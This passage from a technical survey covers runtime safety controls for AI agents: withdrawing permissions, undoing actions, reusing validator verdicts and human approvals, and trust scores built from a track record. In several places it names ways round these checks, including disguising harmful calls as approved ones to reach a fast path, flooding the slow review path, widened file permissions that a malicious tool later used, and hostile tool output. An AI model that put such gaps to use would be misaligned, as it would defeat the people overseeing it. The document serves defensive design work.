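In large systems where several programs, called gateways, control access to tools, it is also hard to confirm that an agent's permissions have been withdrawn. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, describe an agent whose permissions are stored at eight gateways. Two receivers, each responsible for four gateways, get the order to withdraw those permissions. Their receipts don't prove that all eight gateways have carried out the order. A failed test action doesn't prove it either, because the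 gateway may be down.

Before relying on a stop button, an operator can test whether cancelled work keeps running. AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026) suggests starting a simulated database write that takes three seconds, cancelling it after one, and watching the database and the computer's running processes for four more seconds.

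### When nobody knows whether the action happened

Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If the validator then rejects the refund, the shop can't safely charge the customer $40 to reverse it, because the customer may never have received the money. The charge could also time out, and repeating it might take a total of $80 from the customer.

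Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy for the similar problem of retries. After an unclear result, their software checks whether the intended change exists:

- If the change exists, the software does not retry.
- If the change is missing, the software retries with an identifier that lets the server ignore duplicates.
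- If the answer is unclear, perhaps because the database has not updated yet, the software waits and checks again.

The experiment used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated office with two tasks: activating a customer's account and sending exactly one welcome message, and recording an invoice. The simulator injected faults (timeouts, delayed updates, partial changes and conflicts) at three levels, with a 35% chance of a timeout at the highest. There were 300 runs, 25 for each combination of task, fault level and method. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate action.

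| Fault level | Customer task, direct retry | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, direct retry | Invoice task, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

Checking first also raised success on the customer task from 64% to 100% at the highest fault level. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary agent, because the direct-retry agent had instructions not to check and not to use identifiers.

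A separate test suggests that the check matters more than the retry. Duplicates occurred in about 42% of runs when the agent retried directly, about 28% when it checked before retrying, and about 20% when it checked but never retried. For a rejected refund, the shop should likewise check whether the payment happened before trying to reverse it. This requires a reliable way to look up the payment, and Mansoor and colleagues had to write the checks for each task by hand.

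### When a restore erases later work

Suppose the agent changes a customer's address at 2:00 and a colleague adds a delivery note to the same record at 2:05. The validator rejects the new address at 2:10. Restoring the 1:59 version of the record would remove both the rejected address and the colleague's note.

*EvoUndo* (2026) tested this situation with changes to the software that runs an agent. A successful undo had to reverse one change, keep a later valid one and leave everything else alone. Restoring a complete snapshot failed in all 300 trials. The test's design made this inevitable, since an old snapshot cannot contain later changes, but the result still rules out restoring full snapshots to undo changes to any record that several people use.

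The software could instead save the old address and restore only that field. Before restoring it, the software should check that the field still contains the address the agent entered. If a colleague has corrected it since, the old address would be wrong too.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines both methods. It takes snapshots of the files and programs in the agent's isolated workspace, which nobody else uses. For a remote database, it saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them, so it can reverse the changes later. Restoring only the workspace would leave it inconsistent with the database. For example, if an agent cleaned a customer database and wrote a local report on its changes, restoring only the workspace would undo the report but not the changes it described. Planarian added 1% to 3% to the completion time on system and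 database administration tasks.

### When the agent's context is out of date

Even a perfect restore can fail if the agent's context still describes the world as it was before the restore. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that manages cloud servers. After a brief network fault, the agent wrongly concludes that a database has crashed and acts on that belief. An operator restores the database, but the false conclusion is still in the agent's context, so the agent shuts the database down again.

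An agent may also continue as if a reversed action had succeeded. KAIROS tries to prevent this by telling the agent which effects it withheld.

Deleting the text of an abandoned attempt doesn't always remove its influence. To save time, a model's server can store intermediate results from text it has already processed in a KV cache. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests on seven families of open-weight models. Cached results from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. The problem occurs only if the server keeps a session's cache after an attempt ends.

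Long-term memory can bring back old information too. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five systems that store facts for agents, and all of them sometimes returned facts marked as revoked. Agents acted unsafely on those facts, even when their prompt explicitly prohibited it.

But deleting everything about a failed attempt can make the agent repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates claims about the current state from lessons that remain true. In the refund example, the software would delete "the customer has received $40" but keep "a colleague had already paid this customer". The method also returns to the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. It raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks of long tasks.

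### Five steps built on one mistake

One wrong action can require several reversals if later actions used its result. Suppose Ana complains about a broken lamp, but the agent opens a return on Ben's order. It then uses the return number to refund Ben $40, book a courier, email Ben and close Ana's ticket. By the time the validator rejects the return, the agent has finished all five actions.

| Order of reversal | Original step | What reverses it |
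|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 5: close Ana's ticket | Reopen the ticket |
| 2 | Step 3: book a courier to collect Ben's lamp | Cancel the booking |
| 3 | Step 2: refund Ben $40 | Withdraw the payment or ask for it back |
| 4 | Step 1: open a return on Ben's order | Close the return |
| 5 | Step 4: email Ben about the refund and the courier | Send a correction |

The software undoes the actions mostly in reverse order, as in a saga. It keeps the return open until it has cancelled the courier and the refund, because both cancellations may need the return number. The email is an exception. A correction should tell Ben what happened to the money and the courier, so it has to wait until the shop knows.

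The software can also change the order in which it undoes steps that don't depend on each other. If the refund is about to become final and the courier isn't due until tomorrow, it should withdraw the refund first. A dependency graph like Chang and Geng's shows which steps can safely be reordered.

The graph covers only what the software recorded, so it won't show that Ben has already told a neighbor to expect the courier. Sherlock's similarity test keeps later steps when a correction barely changes the earlier text, which avoids some reversals, but changing Ben's order to Ana's affects every step. An early action that many later ones will use is therefore a poor choice to run before its verdict, even if it would be easy to reverse by itself.

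### When a restore is safe

A restored agent can also break a rule by repeating or contradicting something it did before the restore. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*. A checkpoint saves the state of a run, a fork splits the run into alternative branches, a restore returns the run to a checkpoint, and a merge combines branches.

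In one example, an agent is buying a single laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for one purchase and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent could ask for a second approval or buy a second laptop.

A restore is safe under their definition if everything the agent may do next meets these conditions:

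- The agent's actions obey the rules when counted together with everything it was authorized to do before the restore.
- The agent cannot reach a point from which no permitted way to finish exists.
- Every result that the task still requires remains achievable, unless the person or organization that required it has agreed to drop it.

To check these conditions, the software needs four kinds of information:

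1. the structure of the task and its required results
2. which calls refer to the same real action
3. past authorizations and the progress of each call
4. which rules apply to calls still running during the restore

The agent must not be able to edit this record. Zheng and colleagues prove that a complete list of calls and authorizations isn't enough without the links between them. The software couldn't determine whether "approve purchase 42" repeats an earlier request or makes a new one.

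Their algorithm lists every permitted way to finish the task and removes those that could make a required result impossible. If none remain, the algorithm refuses the restore. It checks the record again just before the restore takes effect, in case another call has changed the answer. The researchers checked key parts of the method in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and ran tests with up to 128 possible results.

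The proof covers what the agent may do after a restore, but not how to reverse what it has already done. If the validator has rejected supplier R, the school still has to recover the money it paid. The method only prevents the restored agent from treating that payment as if it had never happened.

### How well agents recover

Blocking an action is different from completing the user's task safely. In *S³*, Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026) measured the difference using an agent in a simulated household. Each task combined a harmless job, such as moving a book to a table, with a dangerous one, such as pouring water onto a television. A separate guard agent checked for danger at each stage. Its recovery module could remove the cause of a problem, such as hostile text in a tool's output, or repair damage in the house.

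In one kind of test, the agent planned a safe action but carried out an unsafe one, so the harm had already happened when the guard detected it. Without the recovery module, the guard detected every case, but no task ended safely. Every task ended safely when the module was added. If the agent spilled water on an appliance, for example, the guard switched the appliance off and removed the water.

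With the other five kinds of risk, the guard could act before any harm occurred. Blocking alone prevented all the dangerous actions, but the agent safely completed only 0% to 14.8% of tasks. With the recovery module, it completed 97.8% to 100%.

Recovery required more guard checks. The average per task rose from 8.8 to 13.3 when harm had already occurred, and from 1.0 to 11.1 when the user's own message contained the attack. Xiao and colleagues did not report how much time the extra checks added.

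The results probably overstate how well an agent would recover elsewhere. The guard followed predefined repair rules that suited the benchmark, and a simulated spill leaves no lasting damage. A shop could write a similar rule to cancel a pending refund, but not to undo an email that a customer has already read.

Guo and colleagues saw an even larger improvement in a Mario platform game, where an agent that could return to earlier checkpoints scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. A game is an ideal setting for undoing actions, because a checkpoint restores everything and nobody outside the game has seen the mistake.

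### What to record before an action runs

The software has to record how to reverse an action before running it. If it waits until afterwards, a crash in between can leave a real payment, such as a $40 refund, with no record of how to reverse it.

| Information | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| An identifier for the action and the agent's run | Refund 1 in run 82 | Refuse late requests after a cancellation and ignore duplicate retries |
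| The old value of anything the action will change | Order status "delivered" | Restore that field without erasing later work |
| The reversing action and its deadline | Withdraw the payment while it is pending, then ask for the money back | Choose between cancelling and compensation |
| A way to check the outcome | Search the payment program for the identifier | Find out what happened after a timeout |
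| The earlier results it uses | The return number from step 1 | Find everything that depends on a rejected step |
| The approval it relies on | Permission for one refund of up to $50 | Prevent a restored agent from using or requesting it twice |

Some details, such as the payment program's reference number, don't exist before the request is sent. The shop should create its own identifier and include it in the request, so that it can find the payment even if the reply never arrives. The software can add the reference number and the result later.

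If the software can't identify a way to undo an action or check its outcome, it should treat the action as irreversible and wait for the safety check's verdict.

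## Reusing a verdict when the same action comes again

Agents often repeat the same action. A programming agent may open the same file dozens of times, and a support agent may look up the same order several times in a conversation. With verdict reuse, once a validator has accepted an action, the software can let the next identical one run immediately and check it in the background or not at all. This relies on a single verdict about that action, rather than the long history of accepted actions used in track-record trust.

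A wrongly reused verdict leaves the system exposed for a few seconds if the software still checks in the background, but until somebody notices the mistake if it skips the check. The definition of "the same action" therefore has to be stricter when no check follows.

### When two actions count as the same

Suppose the support agent refunds a customer $40 for a broken lamp, and a validator accepts the refund. Ten minutes later the agent requests the same refund again, in the same words. The customer may have bought two lamps that both broke. The first request may have timed out, and the agent is retrying it. Or the customer may have talked the agent into paying twice. The shop owes a second refund only in the first case, but the text of the call is identical in all three.

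*Matoi* (Wang, 2026), a design for reusing safety analyses, distinguishes an action from each occurrence of it. In one test, two workers simultaneously requested refunds of $73 each from a shared budget of $100. Either refund was acceptable alone. In all 60 trials, the software paid one and refused the other.

Different text can also describe the same action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) first puts each request into a standard form, so two email requests that differ only in the order of their fields count as one. The software then executes each standardized request only once, and a million copies of one request produced no duplicate actions. But a customer with two broken lamps might get only one refund, because the second request would look like a copy of the first. Including a claim number in each request would distinguish a new refund from a retry.

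Several other things have to match before an old verdict can safely apply.

| What must match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Tool and its code | An update adds a side effect but keeps the tool's name |
| Arguments and target | The money goes to a different customer |
| Caller | One agent uses a permission that another agent obtained |
| User's task | A change that one task needs is suspicious in another |
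| Policy version | The shop has lowered its refund limit |
| State of the world | A colleague has already paid the customer |

It is easy to overlook the caller when reusing a verdict. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes tool servers that store an earlier authorization and apply it to later calls without checking who is making them. The server's code contains a permission check, but the permission may belong to a different agent.

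### Reusing verdicts within one run

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) reuses verdicts on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open or delete a file. One command from a programming agent can cause thousands of these calls. A language model judges whether a call is safe and whether the task needs it, and the call waits for the verdict. At 3.3 seconds per verdict, judging every call would take 25.5 hours for an average task.

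Before consulting the model, the software looks for an existing answer in three places:

1. **Exact verdicts.** If the model has already judged the same operation on the same file or address, its earlier verdict applies, whether it was an acceptance or a rejection.
2. **Standing permissions.** Sixty rules, written in advance, allow routine calls such as running trusted system programs.
3. **Promoted permissions.** When the model allows a call, it can extend the permission to a whole folder. For example, a test that writes one temporary file will probably write others, so the model may allow all writes to that test's temporary folder.

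On ordinary tasks, the software made an average of 28,167 decisions. Standing permissions settled 96.69% of them and reused verdicts settled 3.28%, which left 7.8 for the model. Together, these shortcuts reduced the model's time from 25.5 hours to 25 seconds. Most of that reduction came from the standing permissions, but without reuse the model would have had to make about 930 decisions, which would have taken 51 minutes.

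The complete system still increased the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

Promotion adds a risk because it covers files the model has never checked. In one run, the model let a harmless command read a file listing the computer's active processors, then extended the permission to `/sys`, a folder of information and settings for the whole machine. A malicious tool later read a different setting in that folder without a new check. The setting was not very sensitive, and the model allowed the same read in other tests. Of 340 attempted attacks, 36 succeeded, 2 of them through wrongly reused permissions.

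Reusing a verdict can be unsafe even when the action matches exactly, because a file can change after the verdict. If the model allows a script to run and an attacker then rewrites it, the old permission also covers the new version. AgentBouncer limits the damage by checking the script's system calls, so the rewritten script would need further permission to delete a file or contact an outside address. A refund allowed by a reused verdict gets no such second check, because the refund itself moves the money.

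Joos and Pradel discard all verdicts saved for reuse at the end of each run, because a new task may need different permissions. For example, an agent changing how a user's terminal starts up needs to edit the terminal's startup file, but an agent updating a project's documentation has no reason to, so the same edit could be part of an attack.

### Reusing a person's approval

Human reviews are much slower than automatic checks, so reusing them could save more time. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a way to reuse approvals for irreversible actions, such as publishing a translation. An earlier decision must pass three tests:

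1. The same version of the policy still applies.
2. The new case matches the old one on everything the operator has listed as relevant. The software ignores specified trivial differences, such as line endings, but otherwise requires an exact match.
3. The earlier reviewer's credentials are still valid and sufficient for this action.

If any of the three tests fails, a person reviews the action. If all three pass, the software records a new approval linked to the original decision. A reused approval cannot justify another reuse, which prevents approvals from being extended through a long chain of slightly different cases.

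A separate program holds the password or key needed for the final action. Before using it, the program checks that the run went through the required approval, that the policy and records are the ones fixed at the start, and that the item has not changed since its approval. It also checks that any reuse of a verdict met the three tests.

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed old decisions from three public collections to estimate how many reviews reusing verdicts could avoid. The last column shows the share of avoided reviews in which the reused decision differed from the person's actual decision.

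| Type of review | Past decisions | Reviews avoided | Disagreement among avoided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | about 4–5% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

The high disagreement may be due to what the software compared. For code, it compared the proposed change and the results of automatic tests. For translations, it compared the original passage and the two languages, but not the draft translation. For writing suggestions, it compared the preceding text and the prompt template, but not the suggestion, and a writer can reasonably accept one suggestion and reject another at the same point in a text. The reliability of the second test therefore depends on which information the operator lists as relevant.

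Two reviewers can reasonably reach different decisions, so disagreement doesn't prove that the reused decision was wrong. The collections also contained no reviewer credentials, so the replay could not measure how often the third test would block a reuse.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried skipping reviews by category, without requiring an earlier decision on the same case. Their rule exempted short, low-risk translations that passed automatic checks. It avoided another 8.2% of reviews, but about 63% of those decisions differed from the human reviewer's. The checks covered terminology and structure but could not detect awkward phrasing.

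### Refreshing only what has changed

A strict comparison can also reject verdicts that are still valid. If the software reuses a verdict only when nothing at all has changed, changing the color of the shop's dashboard would force it to check every refund again. Matoi avoids this by recording which facts each analysis used and repeating the analysis only when one of those facts changes.

The software reuses only the analysis of what an action would do. It checks again each time whether the agent is allowed to take the action. In Wang's example, an agent proposes to refund $73 and notify an internal help desk, and the current limit is $80 per refund.

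| What changes | Can the software reuse its analysis? | Can the action go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The dashboard's theme | Yes | Yes, if current permissions and the budget allow it |
| The refund, to $50 | No | Possibly, after a new analysis |
| The notification, to an outside address | No | No, unless somebody has permitted that address |
| The refund limit, to $40 | Yes | No |
| The payment program's reply, which gets lost | Yes | Not again until the software finds out whether the refund happened |

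Finding a stored analysis does not mean the action is permitted. In the fourth row, the analysis correctly predicts a $73 refund, but the shop no longer allows one.

In the first tests, Matoi performed 140 analyses while handling requests, compared with 420 for a version that analyzed every request afresh. Each version also performed 400 analyses in advance, for totals of 540 and 820, but the version without reuse did not use its advance analyses. Response times were almost the same, with 95% of requests finishing within 77.5 milliseconds with Matoi and within 78.2 without reuse. In a later test that counted all the time spent, including setup, reuse reduced the total by 3.49% in one programming language and 1.79% in another.

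Reusing verdicts did not weaken the checks in a simulated bank. With or without reuse, the software completed all five legitimate transfers and refused the attack in all 35 combinations of attack and user policy. But this was an easy test, because every attack tried to send money to the same unapproved account, and a list of permitted recipients would have stopped them all.

The small time savings have a straightforward explanation. Suppose a check takes *v* seconds, looking for a stored verdict takes *w* seconds, and a share *u* of actions finds one that is still valid. Ignoring setup, the average saving per action is

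*uv* − *w*

Matoi's analyses took only about 0.01 to 2 milliseconds, so reuse could save little time. In one test with a large amount of irrelevant data, reuse took 7% longer than a fresh analysis even though every stored result was still valid. AgentBouncer gained much more because each verdict took 3.3 seconds. If a check takes 2 seconds and a lookup takes 10 milliseconds, reuse saves time overall when more than one action in 200 has a valid stored verdict.

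### Verifying a skill instead of each action

An operator can also check a source of actions once and then check its individual actions less often. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes this for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Each skill lists the types of action it may take and has one of four verification levels.

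| Level | Evidence about the skill | Irreversible actions that may need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer vouches that the skill stays within its list | Those outside the list |
| Tested | It has also passed tests with agents that attempt destructive actions | Those outside the list |
| Formal | A computer-checkable proof shows that it stays within its list | Those outside the list |

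Metere describes the last level as an aspiration. Verification removes the wait for a person, but the software still logs every irreversible action at all four levels. An operator sets the level before a session starts, and the agent cannot raise it. If anyone edits the skill, its earlier verification no longer applies.

For tested skills, the software also compares its log with what has actually changed and ends the session if they don't match. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every fault that Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. The faults were of the kinds it was designed to catch, such as an action missing from the log or one that reached the wrong target. The software compares only the type of action and its target, so a log showing a $40 refund would still match if the customer had received $400.

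A verification level is also much broader than a verdict on one action. A tested refund skill may reliably pay the intended customer, but the test doesn't show that a particular customer is owed a refund.

### How a verdict stops being valid

The simplest way to withdraw a verdict is to give it an expiry time. Fatmi's system issues a signed permit for each approved action. The permit expires after a set time and works only for that exact action. But no expiry time suits every case. A permit that lasts an hour could cover both $40 refunds, while one that lasts a minute might expire before a slow agent can use it.

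A verdict should also lapse when something it depends on changes. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) lists nine kinds of dependency: source material, requirements, policy, environment, tools, models, datasets, hardware and authority. The software may reuse old evidence only if its list of relevant dependencies is complete and none of them has changed. If the list may be incomplete, the software has to recheck more, particularly for high-risk actions. Koch's proposal is a design with software tests but no results from real use.

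In 2025, the code editor Cursor had a flaw that left a user's approval of a tool configuration in force after somebody changed that configuration, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025).

A policy change can invalidate many verdicts at once. Fatmi's permits include the policy version and a fingerprint of the relevant state, and the program that carries out the action refuses a permit if either is out of date. In a test on one computer, it refused all 50,000 attempts to use an outdated policy.

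An operator may also revoke a permission directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 should fail even if the agent has stored its credentials, and the software needs a rule for queries already running. Similarly, if an operator stops trusting the reviewer who vouched for a skill, the software should remove that skill from sessions already in progress. Metere lists this as an unsolved problem.

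Restoring an old setting should not automatically restore an old permit. Suppose a manager suspends refunds at noon and allows them again at one o'clock. An earlier analysis of a refund may be valid again, but a permit from that morning should not be. A later version of Matoi handles this by giving permissions a new number whenever somebody changes them, even if the change only restores the previous rules.

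If any of these changes happens after the software's last check, it cannot stop the action. Koch therefore recommends a final recheck immediately before the action takes effect, covering the item, the policy, any revocation and whether somebody has already used the approval. The software has to do this recheck and use the approval in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it could check two refund requests against the same unused approval and let both through.

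Wang tested a final check with an agent that posted comments on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The software sometimes delayed comments to avoid sending too many at once, so Wang placed the check after the delay. When somebody revoked permission between two comments, the first stayed online and the software blocked the second. If they had revoked permission after a request left for GitHub, the software could not have recalled the request.

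### A fast path and a slow path

Surapani and colleagues propose combining these methods. Calls the system has already verified would take a fast path with a brief check, while new or risky calls would take a slow path with a full check and possibly a person's approval. If the fast path takes 10 milliseconds, the slow path takes 5 seconds, and nine in ten calls take the fast path, the average wait falls from 5 seconds to about half a second.

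The hard part is designing the rule that sorts calls between the fast and slow paths. It has to be quick, or it cancels the time saved, and it has to withstand attackers. An attacker could make a harmful call resemble an approved one to get it onto the fast path, or flood the slow path with borderline calls until legitimate ones have to wait. Surapani and colleagues regard defining and formally verifying this rule as an open research problem.

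One option is to store the safety check's decision for each combination of agent, tool and permitted scope, and reuse it when that combination recurs. That might work for order lookups, but twenty $40 refunds could all match the same stored decision, so the software would also have to track how much the agent had already paid.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) offers a more specific rule based on what the agent has read. Calls take the fast path until the agent reads outside content that appears to request an action. After that, every call with a side effect gets a full review. A read gets a full review only if the content seems to request the tool it uses and the user's request doesn't settle its arguments. Results from other reads can still serve as evidence in later reviews, but only as data. The rule responds to a real change in risk, but if the software fails to recognize the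 suspicious content, harmful calls stay on the fast path.

*APPA* (2026) requires a new approval for each call that needs special permission, even if the call repeats an earlier one. Each approval covers one exact call and expires when that call runs. This prevents an old approval from being used for a new action, but an agent making twenty such calls needs twenty approvals. A fast rule can grant some of them, so a person may not have to review all twenty.

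The support agent could use both approaches for different parts of the same decision. A language model might take several seconds to judge that a photo shows a broken lamp, and the shop could reuse that verdict as long as the photo and the policy stay the same. Fast rules would still check the claim number, the amount and the customer's running total before every payment. They would reject a second request for the same lamp, even if its wording matched the first.

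## Trust earned from a track record, and how it is withdrawn

Track-record trust, unlike verdict reuse, relies on how often the validator has accepted actions of the same kind. For example, a shop might make its agent wait for the verdict on each of its first few hundred refunds, then let it issue refunds while the check is still running. The record can apply to a refund for a customer and product that the validator has never checked, but it is weaker evidence than a verdict on that exact refund.

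### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the validator has accepted *s* refunds and rejected *f*. A simple estimate of the chance that the next one is acceptable is

(*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2)

Statisticians call this a Beta-Binomial estimate. It starts from a uniform prior, the assumption that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the estimate before any evidence is 1/2. Each acceptance makes high rates more likely, and each rejection makes them less likely. The formula gives the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each now is.

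After one accepted refund, the estimate is 2/3. It reaches 49/50, or 0.98, after 48 acceptances without a rejection. With one rejection in the record, reaching 0.98 takes 97 acceptances.

The last column of this table gives the success rate that the agent exceeds with 95% probability, because the average alone does not show how uncertain the estimate still is.

| Accepted actions, no rejections | Estimated success rate | Rate exceeded with 95% probability |
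|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 10 | 92% | 76% |
| 48 | 98% | 94% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 99% |

So an agent with 48 clean refunds might still get one in 17 wrong. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the shop needs about 300 refunds without a failure. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99^*n* chance of completing *n* actions without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 299.

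One verified pass is very little evidence that an agent is reliable, because after a single success there is still a one in four chance that it fails more often than it succeeds. Letting the next action skip the wait is reasonable only if it is the same action and meets the conditions for reusing a verdict.

The starting assumption can matter as much as the record. Fareed sets it by how a step depends on the one before it. The value is 0.9 if the earlier step always produces usable output, 0.7 if it produces a list, 0.5 if its output varies a lot, and 1/*k* if it chooses among *k* routes. Each starting value counts as much as two observations, so an estimate that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.98 after only 8 successes. That is acceptable for Fareed's purpose, where a failure only wastes computation. A shop that started its refund agent at 0.9 would be assuming most of the trust it meant to measure.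 Fareed also offers a stricter option that bases the decision on a cautious lower bound, like the one in the last column.

### How fast trust rises and falls

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the Beta-Binomial estimate to decide which information an agent may see and act on. Agents and information have numbered trust levels. If an agent's estimated success rate over its last 100 operations exceeds a threshold such as 0.98, the validator, a separate language model, can promote it by one level. To rise two or more levels at once, the agent needs a longer record, perhaps 150 or 200 operations. A violation is an action unrelated to the task, or output that is illegal, harmful or against policy. A single violation immediately demotes the agent to one level below the information it mishandled.

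Operations on sensitive information count for more, which is sensible but can make promotion too fast. If each operation has a weight of 2, the estimate reaches 0.98 after 24 successes instead of 48. With equal weights of 1, an agent with 99 successes and one violation still scores 100/102, just above 0.98, so it would qualify for promotion again right after its demotion. An operator should therefore start a new record after each demotion. In 332 test scenarios, SAFEFLOW reduced the rate of unsafe actions to zero, from a starting rate between 56% and 79% depending on the model. But Li and colleagues did not test the promotion rule separately, so these results don't support any particular threshold.

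*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a permission system that lowers trust in steps. An agent starts with a score of 0.8. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between its score and 1, and each anomaly cuts the score by 30%. Three anomalies in a row would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses permission to change anything, and after the third it goes into a sandbox. The paper's sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment, so even one anomaly blocks new payments. An agent that drops from 0.8 to 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. A long good record gives little protection, since an agent with a score near 1 would enter the sandbox after four anomalies in a row.

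Requests that the system refuses also count as anomalies. This penalizes an agent that keeps probing for gaps in the rules, but an attacker could exploit it. Three hostile emails that each provoke a forbidden request could shut down a refund agent that has done no damage.

A rule that reacts only to sudden failures can miss a slow decline. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated an agent with six levels of authority, which it gained or lost according to a score combining trust, stability and risk. The agent gained a level after three good readings in a row and lost authority at once if its score fell by more than 0.10 between two readings. When its condition worsened suddenly, it had more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the next 20 intervals. When the same decline took between 5 and 20 intervals,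 it had too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of them. A rule that lowered authority after three bad readings in a row reduced this to about 10 intervals. A minimum score for each level would catch an agent that gets slightly worse every week.

Fareed's system compares recent performance with older performance. If the success estimate for a step falls by more than 20% over 100 trials, compared with the previous 500, the system becomes less likely to start that step early for the next hour. If the cautious lower bound stays below the break-even point for several decisions in a row, early starts stop altogether. The step then has to pass a new trial in shadow mode, in which the software runs it early but uses only the result of the ordinary run. These triggers are adequate when a wrong early start only wastes computation, but they would be far too slow for refunds. An agent with a 99% success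 rate would have to get about 20 of its next 100 refunds wrong before the first trigger took effect.

Trust can also fade without any failure. Tham and colleagues do this for stored routes, which are ways for an agent to call a website's internal interface without opening the site in a browser. In Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026), in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, a route's freshness is

1/(1 + *d*/30)

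where *d* is the number of days since its last update. Freshness is 1/2 after 30 days and 1/4 after 90. It makes up only 15% of a route's ranking, so 30 days without an update cost a route 7.5 points out of 100.

Applying this formula directly to an agent's success estimate would cut an estimate of 0.98 to 0.49 after 30 idle days, which is lower than the 0.5 given to an agent with no record. Halving the evidence would make more sense. The 48 successes would then count as 24, and the estimate would fall to 0.96. Fareed leaves this kind of gradual forgetting as an open problem.

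| Source | What counts as a failure | How fast trust falls |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An action unrelated to the task, or prohibited output | At once, after one violation |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | An abnormal outcome or a refused request | By 30% each time, with a sandbox after three |
| Shihab and colleagues | A sharp drop in a combined score | At once if the drop is sudden, hardly at all if it is gradual |
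| Fareed | A wrong guess about a step's input | Gradually, with automatic shutdown after a sustained decline |
| Tham and colleagues | A failed or timed-out call | Freshness also halves after 30 days without an update |

An operator can't copy a threshold from one of these systems to another, because their failures differ in severity. A success rate of 0.98 is excellent when the failures are wrong guesses, but could be disastrous when they are prohibited output.

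### When agents decide how much to check each other

In the systems above, an operator sets the rules for trust. Agents that work in teams may also adjust their own checking as they learn about each other. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured this with an escape-room game for four agents. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers for a password. In each round an agent can do one of three things:

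- pass
- pay one of its four coins to check another agent's puzzle
- volunteer a password

A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could control when it gave wrong answers. The other agents never saw those answers directly and had to infer mistakes from conflicting results or a volunteer's death. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, which separates trust in a teammate from the model's general caution. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

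| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

With a reliable teammate, the four more capable models reduced their checking by about 60% to 85%. After one failure in the first game, most models checked more than they would have if the teammate had never failed, although Sonnet's average hardly differed. Failures also reversed trust that had already formed. When the teammate failed twice after three reliable games, Opus made 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 for a teammate that never failed.

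Models checked a reliable teammate less within a few games, but after an early failure most had not returned to that level of checking by the eleventh game. After two failures in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 24% when the two failures were four games apart. The simple Beta-Binomial estimate would be the same in both cases.

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost everything and did worst. Its agents survived 44% of the time in the games with failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Rounds in which nobody volunteered a password accounted for 99% of the Flash agents' deaths. Checking everything can therefore cause failure through indecision, at least where waiting is dangerous, as it is by design in this game. A refund can wait five seconds for a verdict without that danger. Indecision was also the main cause of death for every model, and Flash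 may have been worse at the game for other reasons.

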